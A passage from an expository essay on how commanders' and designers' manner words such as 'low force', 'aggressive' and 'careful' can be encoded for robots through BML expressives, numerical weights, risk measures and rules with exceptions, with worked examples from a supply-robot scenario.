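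Almost all of this loss comes from giving up the aircraft. The infantry company has a 60% chance of success whether it destroys or disrupts, so if no aircraft were available, preferring the gentler option would not reduce the chance of success. With only the aircraft available, the same preference would reduce it from 90% to 20%. How much a value lowers the chance of success thus depends on the forces available, which the commander may not know when writing the order.

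Gustavsson gave no source for the percentages, which look like round numbers chosen for illustration. In a real operation they would be estimates, and a staff would struggle to tell 60% from 50%. Even so, setting out the options this way has an advantage over prose, because a commander who sees that "low" means 60% instead of 90% can confirm or withdraw the choice before anyone acts.

### What "low" leaves open

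The example works smoothly because the program treats "low" as a filter that removes options. The rule "Expressives → Style Value" does not require this. An engineer could read "low" in several other ways, all consistent with the grammar, and some of them lead to a different choice:

| How the program reads "low" | What it selects | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer less force only when likelihoods are equal | Destroy with aircraft | 90% |
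| Subtract 20 points from violent options | Destroy with aircraft | 90% |
| Subtract 40 points from violent options | Disrupt with infantry | 60% |
| Remove violent options | Disrupt with infantry | 60% |
| Start with less force, and use more only if it fails | Disrupt with infantry, then Destroy with aircraft | 96% |

The last column gives the likelihoods before any subtraction. A discount, which is a simple form of weighted scoring, changes the decision only if it exceeds 30 points, the gap between the two leading options. With a smaller discount, the commander's "low" would appear in the order but have no effect on what happened. Checking the order afterwards would not reveal this, because the preference would be correctly recorded.

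The reading in the last row may be the closest to what people mean by using little force. The infantry would try first, and the aircraft would attack only if the infantry failed, which would happen 40% of the time. The combined chance of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96%, which is better than any single option. This assumes that a first failure doesn't make the second attempt harder and that the airport can tolerate the delay. If those assumptions are roughly right, a program that removes every violent option at the outset would exclude the best plan.

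The filter also sets no minimum chance of success. If the infantry company were busy elsewhere, the program would select Disrupt with the aircraft, which has a 20% chance of success, although most commanders who asked for low force would rather reconsider than accept a plan that will probably fail. They might say "low, as long as we have at least an even chance", or "low, but ask me if that reduces our chance by more than 20 points". An expressive consists only of a style and a value, so it can't include such a condition.

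The program needs a ranking of the options by violence to apply any of these readings except a change of mind by the commander. Doctrine supplies only part of that ranking: it places Disrupt and Divert below Destroy, but the example gives no order between those two. Doctrine also ranks the verbs alone, although the violence of an action depends on who carries it out and how. Diverting a company with fighter aircraft may be more violent than disrupting it with infantry. Ranking is even harder in a coalition, because Hieb and colleagues expected every nation and service to have some tasks of its own. Staff officers or engineers would have to complete the ranking, and their choices would partly determine what the commander's "low" means.

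The supply robot has no such doctrine. Suppose its order contains "use of power and force: low", and a crowd blocks the valley road. The robot could wait, go back and take the hill track, sound its horn, or edge forward until people moved. Most people would call waiting the gentlest option and edging forward the most forceful. But people might disagree about whether sounding the horn is more forceful than edging forward in silence, and someone would have to decide this before the robot set off.

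The asterisk allows any number of expressives in one statement, but the grammar has no rule for combining them. In the airport example, suppose the commander also specifies "risk taking: low" and the staff judge that sending the aircraft endangers fewer of their own people than sending the company. If both expressives act as filters, low force rules out Destroy and low risk rules out the company. That leaves Disrupt or Divert with the aircraft, and the better of these has a 20% chance of success. Each preference seems moderate by itself, and the commander may never have considered them together.

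An engineer could resolve such a conflict by giving priority to the first expressive listed, letting the program relax one of the two, or having it stop and ask for instructions. A human subordinate would probably notice a problem if the two preferences led to a plan with a one-in-five chance, but the program will flag it only if somebody has set a threshold for doing so.

Tolk and colleagues make a distinction that helps to explain these gaps. They say that information in field reports may be ambiguous, but its representation must not be. In their example, a system must unambiguously record a sighting of roughly ten to twelve soldiers, "likely hostile", near a bridgehead, without making the report more certain than it is. "Use of power and force: low" is a clear representation in this sense, because every program that knows the grammar will extract the same style and value, but the notation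 doesn't define how much force counts as low, which remains as vague as it was in prose.

They met a similar difficulty with conditions such as "the logistical situation is sufficient to enable the attack". A machine needs a function with a threshold, such as a quantity of fuel, but the right quantity depends on terrain, weather and the type of operation. They concluded that such measures must adapt to the situation, and a measure of "low" force would have to adapt too.

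Tolk and colleagues accept that the coalition version of BML also cannot dictate how a receiving system implements a plan, so two recipients may carry out the same valid order differently. They suggest sending the order with a decision matrix, a table that lists which task to perform when a given event occurs during another task. This could cover some matters of style. For example, the supply robot's matrix might specify that if a crowd forms during the delivery, the robot should stop and wait for five minutes. That would be far more definite than "low", but whoever writes the table would have to anticipate the crowd.

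### What became of the proposal

Gustavsson and Hieb tried to bring their work into an international standard. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), which maintains standards for military and other simulations, was then drafting Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML). *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, 2009), presented at SISO's March 2009 workshop, offered their model as a contribution to C-BML and to a related standard for describing military scenarios. The presentation covered expressives, among other topics.

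Two years later Gustavsson completed a doctoral thesis at De Montfort University in England, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*. It addresses the inability of existing data models to represent intent in a form that machines could interpret. Gustavsson reports demonstrations in command systems and simulators, and concludes that such systems can represent, exchange, display and execute intent in his notation. The demonstrations are evidence that systems can pass the data to one another, but not that "low" leads to choices the commander would accept.

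The place of expressives in the later grammar is uncertain. Gustavsson divides intent into eight parts, seven based on Klein's list plus expressives, but at least one published version of the corresponding production rule includes only the first seven. That version puts willingness to take risks under constraints, a category that suits a fixed limit better than a general inclination.

Gustavsson and Hieb (2013) addressed robots more explicitly in *The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, arguing that future command systems would have to accommodate mixed forces of humans and robots. People and software would both need to interpret the same intent, because the situation and even the organisations involved can change during a mission.

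SISO published the first phase of C-BML as a standard in 2014. C-BML does not convey intent explicitly, although its structure could hold it. It takes much of its vocabulary from a data model that transmits intent as free text, a practice BML's designers had set out to replace. In 2020 SISO approved a successor, C2SIM, that covers what C-BML and the scenario standard covered. Neither C-BML nor C2SIM appears to include expressives, so a commander who wants to send "use of force: low" to a coalition partner's robot would still need a private agreement on both format and meaning.

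BML itself has been used with some real machines. Researchers in Germany adapted its grammar for commanding teams of robots, and a Norwegian team used BML to give orders to an unmanned boat and an unmanned off-road vehicle. The Norwegian vehicles could move to a point, follow a route, patrol and survey an area on their own. The team sometimes wanted to make small adjustments to a vehicle's behaviour or give it fairly detailed instructions. They found that neither BML nor the standards for remote control suited this well, so they devised their own interim solutions. A style setting might have helped with some of the adjustments, though an operator who wants a vehicle to keep further from the shore can more easily specify a distance.

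Researchers have continued to work on formal languages for intent. In 2022 McDermott and Folds described RECITAL, which covers both rules of engagement and commander's intent and is meant for command systems in which several human teams manage autonomous machines. Other researchers have tried using software to read intent that the commander has written as free text, because translating it by hand takes time that a staff may not have.

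## Aggressiveness as a set of numerical weights

A program can read "use of power and force: low" in Gustavsson's notation, but it has no fixed way to act on that instruction. Other engineers have tied words like "aggressive" directly to weights, the numbers that set how much each consideration counts relative to the others when software scores its options. They have used such weights to steer real robots, move simulated soldiers and divide up the use of a military network. The weights apply to different things in each case, so "aggressive" means something different in each system.

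### A slider for a team of robots

Ali and Arkin (2000), in *Multiagent Teleautonomous Behavioral Control*, describe software that lets one person influence a whole team of robots without steering each one. Every robot runs several simple behaviours at once. One produces an arrow, or vector, pointing towards the destination, and another produces an arrow pointing away from nearby obstacles. Further behaviours keep the robots apart, hold them in formation or add a little random movement. The software multiplies each vector **v** by a weight *g*, called a gain, and adds the results:

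**V** = *g*₁**v**₁ + *g*₂**v**₂ + … + *g*ₙ**v**ₙ

The robot then drives in the direction of **V**. No behaviour overrides another, so a strong pull towards the goal can cancel a weak push away from a wall.

An operator needs some knowledge of how the behaviours work to set the gains one by one, so Ali and Arkin added sliders named after personality traits. Moving the Aggressiveness slider up increases the gain on reaching the goal and reduces the gain on avoiding obstacles, which generally makes the robots' paths more direct and more hazardous. Moving it down makes them longer and safer. A second slider, Wanderlust, makes the robots move more randomly and give less weight to staying in formation.

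Ali and Arkin give the direction of these changes but no formula for their size. A simple formula shows why the size matters. Suppose the slider *a* runs from 0 to 1, and the robot multiplies the goal's pull by *a* and the obstacles' push by 1 − *a*. The supply robot wants to pass between two market stalls. At the mouth of the gap, before weighting, the goal pulls it forward with a strength of 1 and the stalls push it back with a strength of 1.5. The net push forward is *a* − 1.5(1 − *a*), which is positive once *a* exceeds 0.6. A crate directly in its path pushes back with a strength of 4 just before contact, so the robot drives into the crate once *a* exceeds 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the robot gets through the gap but stops before hitting the crate.

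The experiment with real robots was similar. Two robots, each about three feet tall and 32 inches across, had to reach a point beyond a dead end built from chairs. There was a gap between the chairs, but at the default setting the robots did not enter it and got stuck. They were running under MissionLab, a system that executes military-style plans with real or simulated vehicles. The operator sat two floors above, watched a plot of their positions on a screen, and could talk by walkie-talkie to an observer in the room. The operator slowly raised the aggressiveness until both robots got through.

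Ali and Arkin advise operators to raise the setting in small steps and lower it afterwards. If the setting is too high, the robots may charge through obstacles on the way to the goal. The test was a demonstration with no success rate, but it showed that a person can control robots with a manner word, such as "aggressive", without adjusting the underlying gains. That person had to know about the gap, watch the robots and decide when they had become aggressive enough.

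The same article reports that, in simulations, human help cut the time for a collecting task by 33% and for a vacuuming task by 4%. The operator helped by nudging the robots with an on-screen joystick, so these figures are not evidence about the slider.

### Personality weights in EINSTein

*EINSTein*, by Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses in Virginia, uses weights to simulate combat between small units. It gives each simulated soldier or vehicle, called an agent, a "personality" made up of six weights, one for each of the following: healthy friends, healthy enemies, injured friends, injured enemies, the agent's own flag and the enemy's flag. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 1. The agent is drawn towards things with positive weights and driven away from things with negative ones.

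At each step the agent gives a penalty to every square it can reach, including the one it occupies, and moves to the square with the lowest. In outline, the penalty is

*Z* = Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* *D̄ₖ* / (√2 *r*) + Σ*_f* *w_f* (*D_f*, new / *D_f*, old)

The first sum runs over the four kinds of agent. *D̄ₖ* is the average distance from the square to the agents of kind *k* within sensor range *r*. The second sum runs over the two flags and compares the agent's distance from each flag after the move with its distance before.

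Thresholds can override the personality. With one threshold, an agent engages the enemy only if the number of friends nearby minus the number of enemies reaches a set value. In *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL*, which covers EINSTein's predecessor, Ilachinski (1997) calls both sides in a sample battle "relatively aggressive" because one would fight when outnumbered by up to three (a threshold of −3) and the other when outnumbered by up to six (−6). "Aggressive" here means willing to accept bad odds. An agent with a large weight on enemies is aggressive in another sense, because it seeks them out. An engineer can set the threshold and the weight independently.

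The penalty formula has some odd effects if an engineer borrows it for the supply robot. People in the street would replace the other agents, and the clinic would replace the flag. In this example, people have a weight of −0.3 and the clinic has a weight of 0.7. The robot's sensor range is five squares, and the clinic is 20 squares away. If the robot goes two squares straight ahead, people will be two squares away on average. If it steps aside, they will be four squares away, but the robot will be no closer to the clinic. The robot steps aside because that has the lower penalty, about 0.530 compared with 0.545 for going straight.

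If the same people are in front of the robot when the clinic is only four squares away, two squares of progress halve the remaining distance instead of cutting it by a tenth. Going straight scores about 0.265 and stepping aside still scores about 0.530, so the robot chooses the lower score and drives close past the people. Its personality hasn't changed, but the formula gives progress more influence as the goal gets nearer. The formula also averages distances, so fifty people count no more than one person at their average distance.

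None of this is a problem for a researcher who uses EINSTein as intended, to explore how patterns of battle arise from simple rules. *EINSTein Goes to War* (Fredlake and Wang, 2008) reviews several years of such studies. The simulation reproduced the military rule of thumb that attackers need about three times as many troops as defenders. In the simulation, a side also suffered heavier losses when its squads could communicate, a result that Fredlake and Wang reject as an artefact of the model. Communication helped the squads find the enemy, but they attacked without coordinating because nothing in their rules made them coordinate.

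The agents fought more when their information improved, even though their weights stayed the same. How aggressively an agent with a given personality behaves therefore also depends on what it can do and detect, and an engineer who upgrades a robot's sensors may have to set the weights again.

EINSTein can also work backwards from a mission to a personality. The user scores missions with a second set of weights, and a search program breeds agents that score well. In the 1997 guide the score is

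*F* = *a*₁*m*₁ + *a*₂*m*₂ + … + *a*₁₀*m*₁₀

where each *m* measures one objective, such as a short time to the goal or few friendly casualties. These weights apply to results, whereas the personality weights apply to single moves. Fredlake and Wang doubt that analysts could always interpret what the search produces. They ask how one would describe the bred personalities in words, and what to make of agents that complete a mission only with certain values of a weight that corresponds to nothing in real life. A commander who asked why a robot had moved as it did might get a correct list of numbers and learn very little from it.

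Modellers have also given simulated commanders personality traits. McKenzie, Petty and Catanzaro (2003), in *An Experimental Application of a Trait-Based Personality Model*, argue that automated commanders who all follow doctrine precisely are unrealistic, because real ones vary. Matching a robot's numerical traits to one particular commander is harder than using such traits to produce a believable range of commanders for a simulation.

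### A commander's policy as a score

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* starts from the ways people hand work to subordinates. A supervisor can give a goal, a plan, a list of things to avoid or a list of things to include. When circumstances are too hard to foresee for any of these, the supervisor can state a policy, a set of judgements about which outcomes would be better or worse. The subordinate then tries to do as well as possible by those judgements.

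In its simplest form, each statement in a policy pairs a condition with a value. A program checks which conditions a plan would meet and scores the plan from their values, for example by adding them up. Suppose the supply robot's commander gives +4 for arriving before noon, −5 for passing within two metres of a person and −2 for driving on loose ground. The valley road gets the robot there before noon but passes within two metres of people, so it scores −1. The hill track is loose and gets the robot there after noon, so it scores −2, and the robot takes the valley road. If the commander wants the robot to be more careful and doubles both negative values, the valley road scores −6 and the hill track −4, so the robot takes the hill track.

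A commander can read and dispute a list like this far more easily than a list of gains. The statements also apply to routes that their writers hadn't considered. But each condition is either true or false, so passing one person incurs the same penalty as passing two hundred unless somebody adds a statement about crowds.

In 2000, Funk, Miller and two colleagues built a policy system for allocating network capacity on a battlefield, rather than for choosing routes. A commander could give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, then give 0.8 to weather information from a particular satellite that a reconnaissance task had requested for a particular division. Where statements overlapped, the program normally checked them from most to least specific and used the first that matched. They also explored partial credit, so that a request for fresh, accurate data would receive some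 of its points if the network could deliver only older data.

Commanders at different levels may disagree about importance, so the system let each one specify how to combine his value with the value from below. In Miller's illustration, the lowest commander gives a request an importance of 0.9. The next commander up assigns 0.5 and overrides the first. The top commander assigns 0.7 and averages it with the 0.5, for a final importance of 0.6. This stops a subordinate from marking everything as urgent, but none of the three commanders chose the final number. If the number represented care around bystanders, it would be hard to say whose value the robot was following.

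Miller describes this work as a proof of concept that had not yet been rigorously evaluated with human users. It shows that software can automatically apply a commander's stated values, but not that commanders can state values that produce the results they want.

### A price on losing the load

The difficulty of choosing a weight appears even when only two things matter. Suppose the supply robot scores each route by

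cost = minutes + *L* × probability of losing the load

and takes the route with the lowest cost. *L* is the weight on a loss, measured in minutes. It is the delay that the commander would accept to avoid losing the load for certain. Route A takes 20 minutes with a 10% risk, and route B takes 50 minutes with a 2% risk. The costs are 20 + 0.10*L* and 50 + 0.02*L*, which are equal when *L* is 375. Below that the robot takes A, and above it B.

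The value of *L* that counts as "careful" depends on the routes available. Between A and B, the robot takes the safer route if *L* is more than 375. But suppose that B is closed and the alternative to A is route C, which takes 30 minutes with an 8% risk. The robot then chooses C over A only if *L* is more than 500. A robot with an *L* of 400 therefore takes the safer route when choosing between A and B, but the riskier one between A and C.

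The robot is consistent. An *L* of 400 makes each percentage point of risk worth four minutes. Switching from A to B adds 30 minutes and removes eight points, or 3.75 minutes per point, so the robot switches. Switching from A to C adds 10 minutes and removes two points, or five minutes per point, so it stays with A. Somebody who saw only the first choice would probably call the robot careful, and somebody who saw only the second might call it careless. Raising *L* to 600 would give the safer route in both cases, but an engineer would then find another pair of routes in which the safer one takes too long for the small risk it removes, so the word "careful" does not determine a single weight.

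If all three routes are open, the robot never takes C, whatever the value of *L*. C has a lower weighted total than A only when *L* is above 500, and a lower total than B only when *L* is below about 333. A commander might still have good reason to want C, for example if the clinic closes in 40 minutes and a 10% risk seems too high. The commander can't express that preference with any single weight on loss, because a robot that minimizes a weighted sum never chooses a compromise that is slightly worse than a mixture of the two extremes.

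### Four readings of "careful"

Raising *L* is the simplest way to make the robot more careful. It changes only how much delay the robot will accept to avoid a given amount of harm. An increase in risk from 2% to 4% still adds exactly as much to the cost as an increase from 10% to 12%. The robot is also risk-neutral in the economist's sense, because it compares options only by their average cost. It would accept a small chance of disaster as readily as a frequent nuisance with the same average cost.

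Many people would say a careful driver pays special attention to rare bad outcomes. An engineer can express this by leaving *L* alone and changing how the software treats the spread of possible costs. One method, from expected utility theory, is to convert each cost *x* into a utility *u*(*x*) that falls faster and faster as costs rise, such as −*x*², and then average the utilities. Another method is to use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. At the extreme, the software compares routes only by their worst possible outcomes.

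These methods give different results for the supply robot. With *L* at 300, a safe run on route A has a cost of 20, and a run that loses the load has a cost of 320. The corresponding costs are 50 and 350 for B, and 30 and 330 for C.

| What the software minimises | A | B | C | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 50 | 56 | 54 | A |
| Average squared cost | 10,600 | 4,900 | 9,540 | B |
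| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 320 | 170 | 330 | B |
| Cost of the worst possible run | 320 | 350 | 330 | A |

Squaring the costs or averaging the worst 5% of runs (CVaR) moves the robot from A to B, although the weight the commander gives to a lost load has not changed. If B is closed, the squared cost favours C, but CVaR favours A, the riskier route. On both A and C, the robot loses the load in every one of the worst 5% of runs, so the difference between an 8% and a 10% chance of loss does not affect CVaR, and the faster route scores better. The most pessimistic robot, which considers only the worst possible run, always takes the quickest and most dangerous route, because any of the three might end in a loss.

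Officers do seem to reason about bad cases. For *Threat and Control in Military Decision Making*, Waldenström, Ekenberg and Danielsson (2009) interviewed nine Swedish naval officers about how they plan missions. Six treated uncertainty as almost the same as threat or danger, though this may be partly because the Swedish word for "uncertain" also means "insecure". Four dealt with uncertainty by reasoning from the worst case. When they knew which enemy ships they faced, they judged the threat by those ships. The less they knew, the closer their estimate came to the worst plausible combination of ships.

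These officers avoid the robot's mistake because they consider only "plausible" outcomes. If the commander ignores any outcome with a chance below 5%, the worst remaining outcome on B is a safe arrival after 50 minutes, while on A it is still a lost load, so B is clearly better. But the choice now depends on the commander's cutoff, and at 1% the robot would choose A again. For decision support, Waldenström and colleagues suggest choosing the course of action that minimises the expected threat instead of reasoning from the worst case, and they caution that what people do isn't necessarily a good guide to what they should do.

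"Careful" can also mean leaving more room. A robot moving at speed *v* needs a clear distance ahead of at least

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *kσ*

Here *τ* is the robot's reaction time, *b* is its braking rate and *σ* is the typical error in its distance measurements. The factor *k* sets the extra allowance for error, and a more careful robot has a larger *k*. With a reaction time of half a second, braking of 1.5 m/s² and a typical error of 20 cm, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs 1.7 metres when *k* is 1 and 2.1 metres when *k* is 3. If people in the market keep crossing two metres ahead, the robot with a *k* of 1 keeps its speed, while the one with a *k* of 3 has to slow to about 1.4 m/s.

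The main advantage of such a margin is that it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability of an accident. If the 10% and the 2% are wrong, the weighted score becomes unreliable, but the margin still gives some protection. Its weakness is that the robot keeps the same distance even where this achieves little, which is why the robots got stuck in front of the gap in the chairs.

Finally, a careful person often finds out more before acting. Suppose that all the risk on route A comes from one stretch of track. There is a 10% chance that rain has washed it away, in which case the robot will lose the load, and otherwise the route is safe. A small drone can check the track in five minutes. If the track is sound, the robot takes A, and if not, it takes B. With *L* at 300, B costs 56, so the expected cost of checking first is

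5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 56 = 28.6

Without the check, the robot's best option is A, at a cost of 50. The information lowers the expected cost by 26.4 minutes, not counting the time for the check, so the robot should accept any check shorter than that. With *L* at 50, the information lowers it by only 1.9 minutes, and the robot should go without checking.

This kind of care often gets the load there sooner. Nine times out of ten the track is sound and the medicine arrives after 25 minutes, while a robot that only avoids risk takes 50. Checking doesn't help if no result would change the route, or if waiting is itself dangerous. Waldenström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Israeli Army officers also collected more information, as one of five ways of coping with uncertainty.

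A commander who says "careful" could mean one or more of these, and each requires a separate change to the software. Putting more weight on loss, or more attention on the worst runs, changes the route. A wider margin changes how the robot drives along the route, and a check delays the start.

### Objections to weights, and possible remedies

One objection is that a weight's meaning changes with the situation. The robot with an *L* of 400 looked careful with one pair of routes and careless with another, and the borrowed EINSTein personality kept well away from people until it came near the clinic. The usual remedy is to work out the weight from the commander's answers to questions about particular routes, instead of asking him to name a value for *L*. If he prefers B to A, *L* must be above 375. If he also prefers A to C, it must be below 500, which gives a range narrow enough for an engineer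 to use.

People don't answer such questions with perfect consistency, so an engineer may prefer to fit a probability. A common choice is

*P*(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(cost of A − cost of B)))

where a large *β* describes a commander who nearly always picks the cheaper option and a small *β* one who often wavers. The software then looks for the values of *L* and *β* that make the commander's actual answers most likely.

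Inconsistent answers can also be informative. A commander who prefers A to B and C to A has implied that *L* is both below 375 and above 500. He may have made a mistake, or he may have noticed something the formula leaves out, such as the clinic's closing time, which rules out the 50-minute route. An engineer who averages the two answers will get a weight of about 440, which makes the robot choose B over A and A over C, the opposite of both the commander's preferences. It would be better to ask him why he gave those answers. The ranking of options that Winner and colleagues used to compare commanders with their subordinates would also reveal such conflicts.

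Even with a consistent commander, one calibration won't suit every mission, because *L* is a ratio between the value of the load and the value of time, and both vary. A commander who answered the questions with bandages in mind would answer differently about insulin for a patient who needs it within the hour. The examples therefore have to resemble the mission, and the commander may have to answer new ones when the mission changes.

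A further objection is that one setting changes several things at once. When the operator raised Aggressiveness to get two robots through a gap in some chairs, the robots avoided all static obstacles less strongly, not just the chairs. A robot that senses its surroundings only by ultrasound would probably treat a person standing still as a static obstacle. The setting also applied to the whole team, including any robot far from the gap.

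Engineers can address this by giving the supply robot separate gains for crates and people, and connecting the slider only to the gain for crates. This makes the control panel more complicated. Ali and Arkin combined the gains so that the operator wouldn't have to understand them, and each additional slider gives the operator more to understand. A reasonable compromise may be to keep one slider for the manner word and not connect it to any gain that the commander would never want to vary.

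The most serious objection concerns things that nobody should trade at all. Suppose an engineer adds the probability *q* of injuring a bystander to the formula:

cost = minutes + *L* × *p* + *H* × *q*

where *p* is the probability of losing the load. With *H* set at 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks, the robot seems to value people very highly. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury adds only ten minutes to the cost of a route, so the robot will accept that chance to save eleven. Over a thousand such runs, the chance of at least one injury is almost one in ten. A larger *H* raises the price of an injury, but the robot will still pay it if the saving is big enough.

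The alternative is to take such matters out of the sum and make them constraints. The robot then minimises minutes + *L* × *p* only among routes that stay off the bridge and keep *q* below a fixed limit. Miller makes this separation when he lists actions and states to avoid as one form of delegation and policy as another. Constraints can also express preferences that weights cannot. If the commander limits the chance of losing the load to 9% and otherwise wants the fastest route, the robot takes route C, which it would not take under any value of *L*.

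Constraints have their own drawbacks. They are rigid, so a speed limit of 10 km/h applies even on an empty road. The limit on *q* can't be zero, because a moving vehicle always has some chance of hitting somebody, so the commander still has to name an acceptable risk. Several constraints together may also leave no route at all. Miller says a subordinate who cannot keep within the constraints should report it. The supply robot would therefore stop and ask the commander, and an engineer has to decide what it does if the radio is down.

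With any mix of weights and constraints, the software can show the commander the likely results beforehand, as Gustavsson's percentages did for "low" force. The display would show "thirty minutes later, with the risk of losing the load down from 10% to 2%" instead of "*L* = 400". It could also show that the robot would choose differently if *L* were below 375.

Such a display is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the real risk on route B is 5%, the switching point rises from 375 to 600, and a robot with an *L* of 400 should take A. If the real risk is 1%, the switching point falls to about 333 and B remains the right choice. If the display shows "between 1% and 5%" instead of "2%", the commander can see that the risk is uncertain and ask somebody to check route B first.

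## Rules with exceptions derived from a value

A conditional rule, such as "when a person is near, drive slowly", is much easier to read than a robot's neural network weights, and its writer can add exceptions for cases in which driving slowly would be a mistake. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for deriving such rules from values. The procedure was written for care robots, but turning a commander's "careful" into rules presents much the same problem.

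The procedure covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. "Empathetic" refers to the robot's designers, who have to imagine how its behaviour will affect others. People write all the rules, and Townsend and colleagues don't expect the robot to feel anything.

### From a principle to a rule

The example is a robot that helps a person at home get dressed and monitors the person's well-being. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers work through the procedure's five stages together.

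In the first stage, Townsend and colleagues choose the principles that matter for the task. They start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and add principles from law and professional codes, without ranking any of them in advance. For the dressing robot, the relevant principles include respecting the user's autonomy and privacy and avoiding harm. A single principle can lead to different actions. Respect for a user's dignity might mean addressing her by her title, keeping her medical details confidential, letting her make her own tea, leaving doors open so that she can move about, or helping her put on religious dress.

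The second stage connects the principles to the robot's capabilities. A robot can't act on "autonomy" directly, so the group looks for proxies, such as the user's assent or her instructions. The engineers list what the robot can do, including recognising speech, talking, calling a support team, and opening and closing the curtains. Speech recognition lets the robot receive instructions, so the group can write a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, such as recognising facial expressions, the engineers must add that capability or the group must drop the rule.

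In the third stage, the group looks for ways the rule could harm something that matters. For example, opening the curtains while the user is undressed would expose her to people outside. In the fourth stage, the group resolves the resulting conflict between autonomy and privacy by deciding which matters more in this situation. It then adds a defeater, a condition introduced by "unless" under which the original rule no longer applies. Here the group puts privacy first, so the robot keeps the curtains closed if the user is undressed and tells her why.

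In the fifth stage, the group labels the rule as social, legal, ethical or cultural, estimates how severely it affects each principle, and looks for new problems. A robot that refuses an instruction may upset the user badly, and Townsend and colleagues rate this harm as severe. They therefore add another defeater:

The robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless she is undressed. In that case, it keeps them closed and explains why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them.

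The group then examines the longer rule in the same way. Another defeater might allow the robot to open the curtains at night if the lights are off. The group stops when another round would not make anyone more confident in the rule.

When several exceptions apply at once, their order determines what the robot does. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), the last "unless" whose condition holds takes priority. One of the paper's rules is for a robot that guides patients through exercises. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks what he would like to do. If the exercises have caused him a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. The exception for a physical problem comes last, so the robot will not urge on a patient who is hurt.

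### A rule for the supply robot

Suppose the commander tells the supply robot to take medicine to the village and "be careful near the villagers". The principle is to avoid harming them. The robot can detect people up to 15 metres away, measure the width of the road and control its speed and direction. It can't tell a child from an adult, so a rule about children would require better sensors. Distance and speed are proxies that it can measure. The preliminary rule might be:

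> When a person is within 5 metres, drive at no more than 3 km/h and stay at least 2 metres away.

These numbers are illustrative. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier market example, the robot moving at 3 km/h stops in about 0.65 metres, so two metres leaves a reasonable margin.

A villager points out that the lane between the first houses is too narrow for the robot to stay two metres away from anyone. If it crept past, people would have to press themselves against a wall. The group adds an exception for roads that are too narrow, where the robot stops until the person has passed.

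An engineer then points out that rocks fall from a slope onto part of the road, so slowing down there endangers the load and anyone behind the robot. The group adds another exception: if rocks may fall on that stretch, the robot keeps moving at up to 6 km/h.

Each exception is a sensible interpretation of "careful", but they conflict where the road narrows beneath the slope. If a woman is walking towards the robot there, it should stop under the narrow-road exception and keep moving under the rockfall exception. If the rockfall exception comes last, the robot drives past her at 6 km/h with less than two metres between them. It needs nearly 1.8 metres to stop from that speed, so it may hit her if she stumbles. If the narrow-road exception comes last, the robot stops beneath the slope and she has to squeeze past it where rocks may fall on them both.

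The software will easily choose one of these actions, but the group may never have considered the combination. Once it does, the group could write a separate rule requiring the robot to wait at the start of the narrow stretch until the stretch is empty. This would prevent most such meetings, though somebody could still enter from the other end.

An exception replaces the whole response, including the parts that nobody meant to change. For example, the rockfall exception mentions only speed, so on a wide road beneath the slope the robot would no longer have to stay two metres away from people. To keep that requirement, the writer has to repeat the distance in the exception.

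### Who decides when exceptions conflict

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people settle such conflicts before the robot encounters them. The paper uses a decision ladder, a diagram that traces a decision from the first alert, through the options and goals, to the action. Software can handle the lower parts of the ladder, such as noticing an alert and carrying out a procedure. People compare the goals at the top and choose between them, and engineers turn that choice into rules.

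In the example, a care robot offers a user medicine and the user refuses it. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm may favour giving the medicine anyway. The answer depends on whether the medicine is critical and how urgently the user needs it:

| Medicine | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
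| Critical, moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
| Not critical | Accepts the refusal and counts it |
| Not critical, ten refusals in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

To make the choice fairer, the people choosing a rule imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy, an idea that Townsend and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. In the supply robot example, they could be the woman in the lane, somebody stuck behind the robot or the patient waiting for the medicine. This might make them less willing to put the delivery ahead of the woman's safety, but they could still disagree about the rule.

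The medicine case is hypothetical, and no doctors, carers or patients had yet been asked to complete a ladder. The paper also doesn't claim that the resulting choices are morally correct. Many carers would want to discuss at length whether the robot should ever give medicine to somebody who has refused it.

This example changes meaning when it is translated from English into the formal version. In English, the robot waits for two hours if the urgency is moderate or low. In the formal version, the longer time limit applies only if the urgency is below medium, so a user with medium urgency gets the medicine within a minute. The formal version also requires the robot to act "within" two hours, so it can act at once instead of waiting. A nurse who approved the English rule would therefore have approved different behavior from the robot's.

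### Reading, checking and disputing the rules

Mistakes like these are easier to find in a rule than in a set of weights. A villager can object that two metres is too close for a child on a bicycle, and an engineer can change the number without affecting the rest of the robot's behaviour. Townsend and colleagues kept the word "unless" in their formal language because lawyers, ethicists and social scientists had recommended that form, although "if A and not C, then B" means the same thing.

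De Sanctis and colleagues asked experts to review their nine rules for the exercise robot. One rule lets the robot share a patient's data, except when the patient hasn't consented or the person asking has no authorisation. Two experts thought the exception protected the patient's autonomy. Another thought it only reflected a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted that view. The experts could debate this because the rule was written in plain words. In a country with different laws, the designers may be free to drop the exception if it is only a legal requirement, but they should probably keep it if it protects autonomy.

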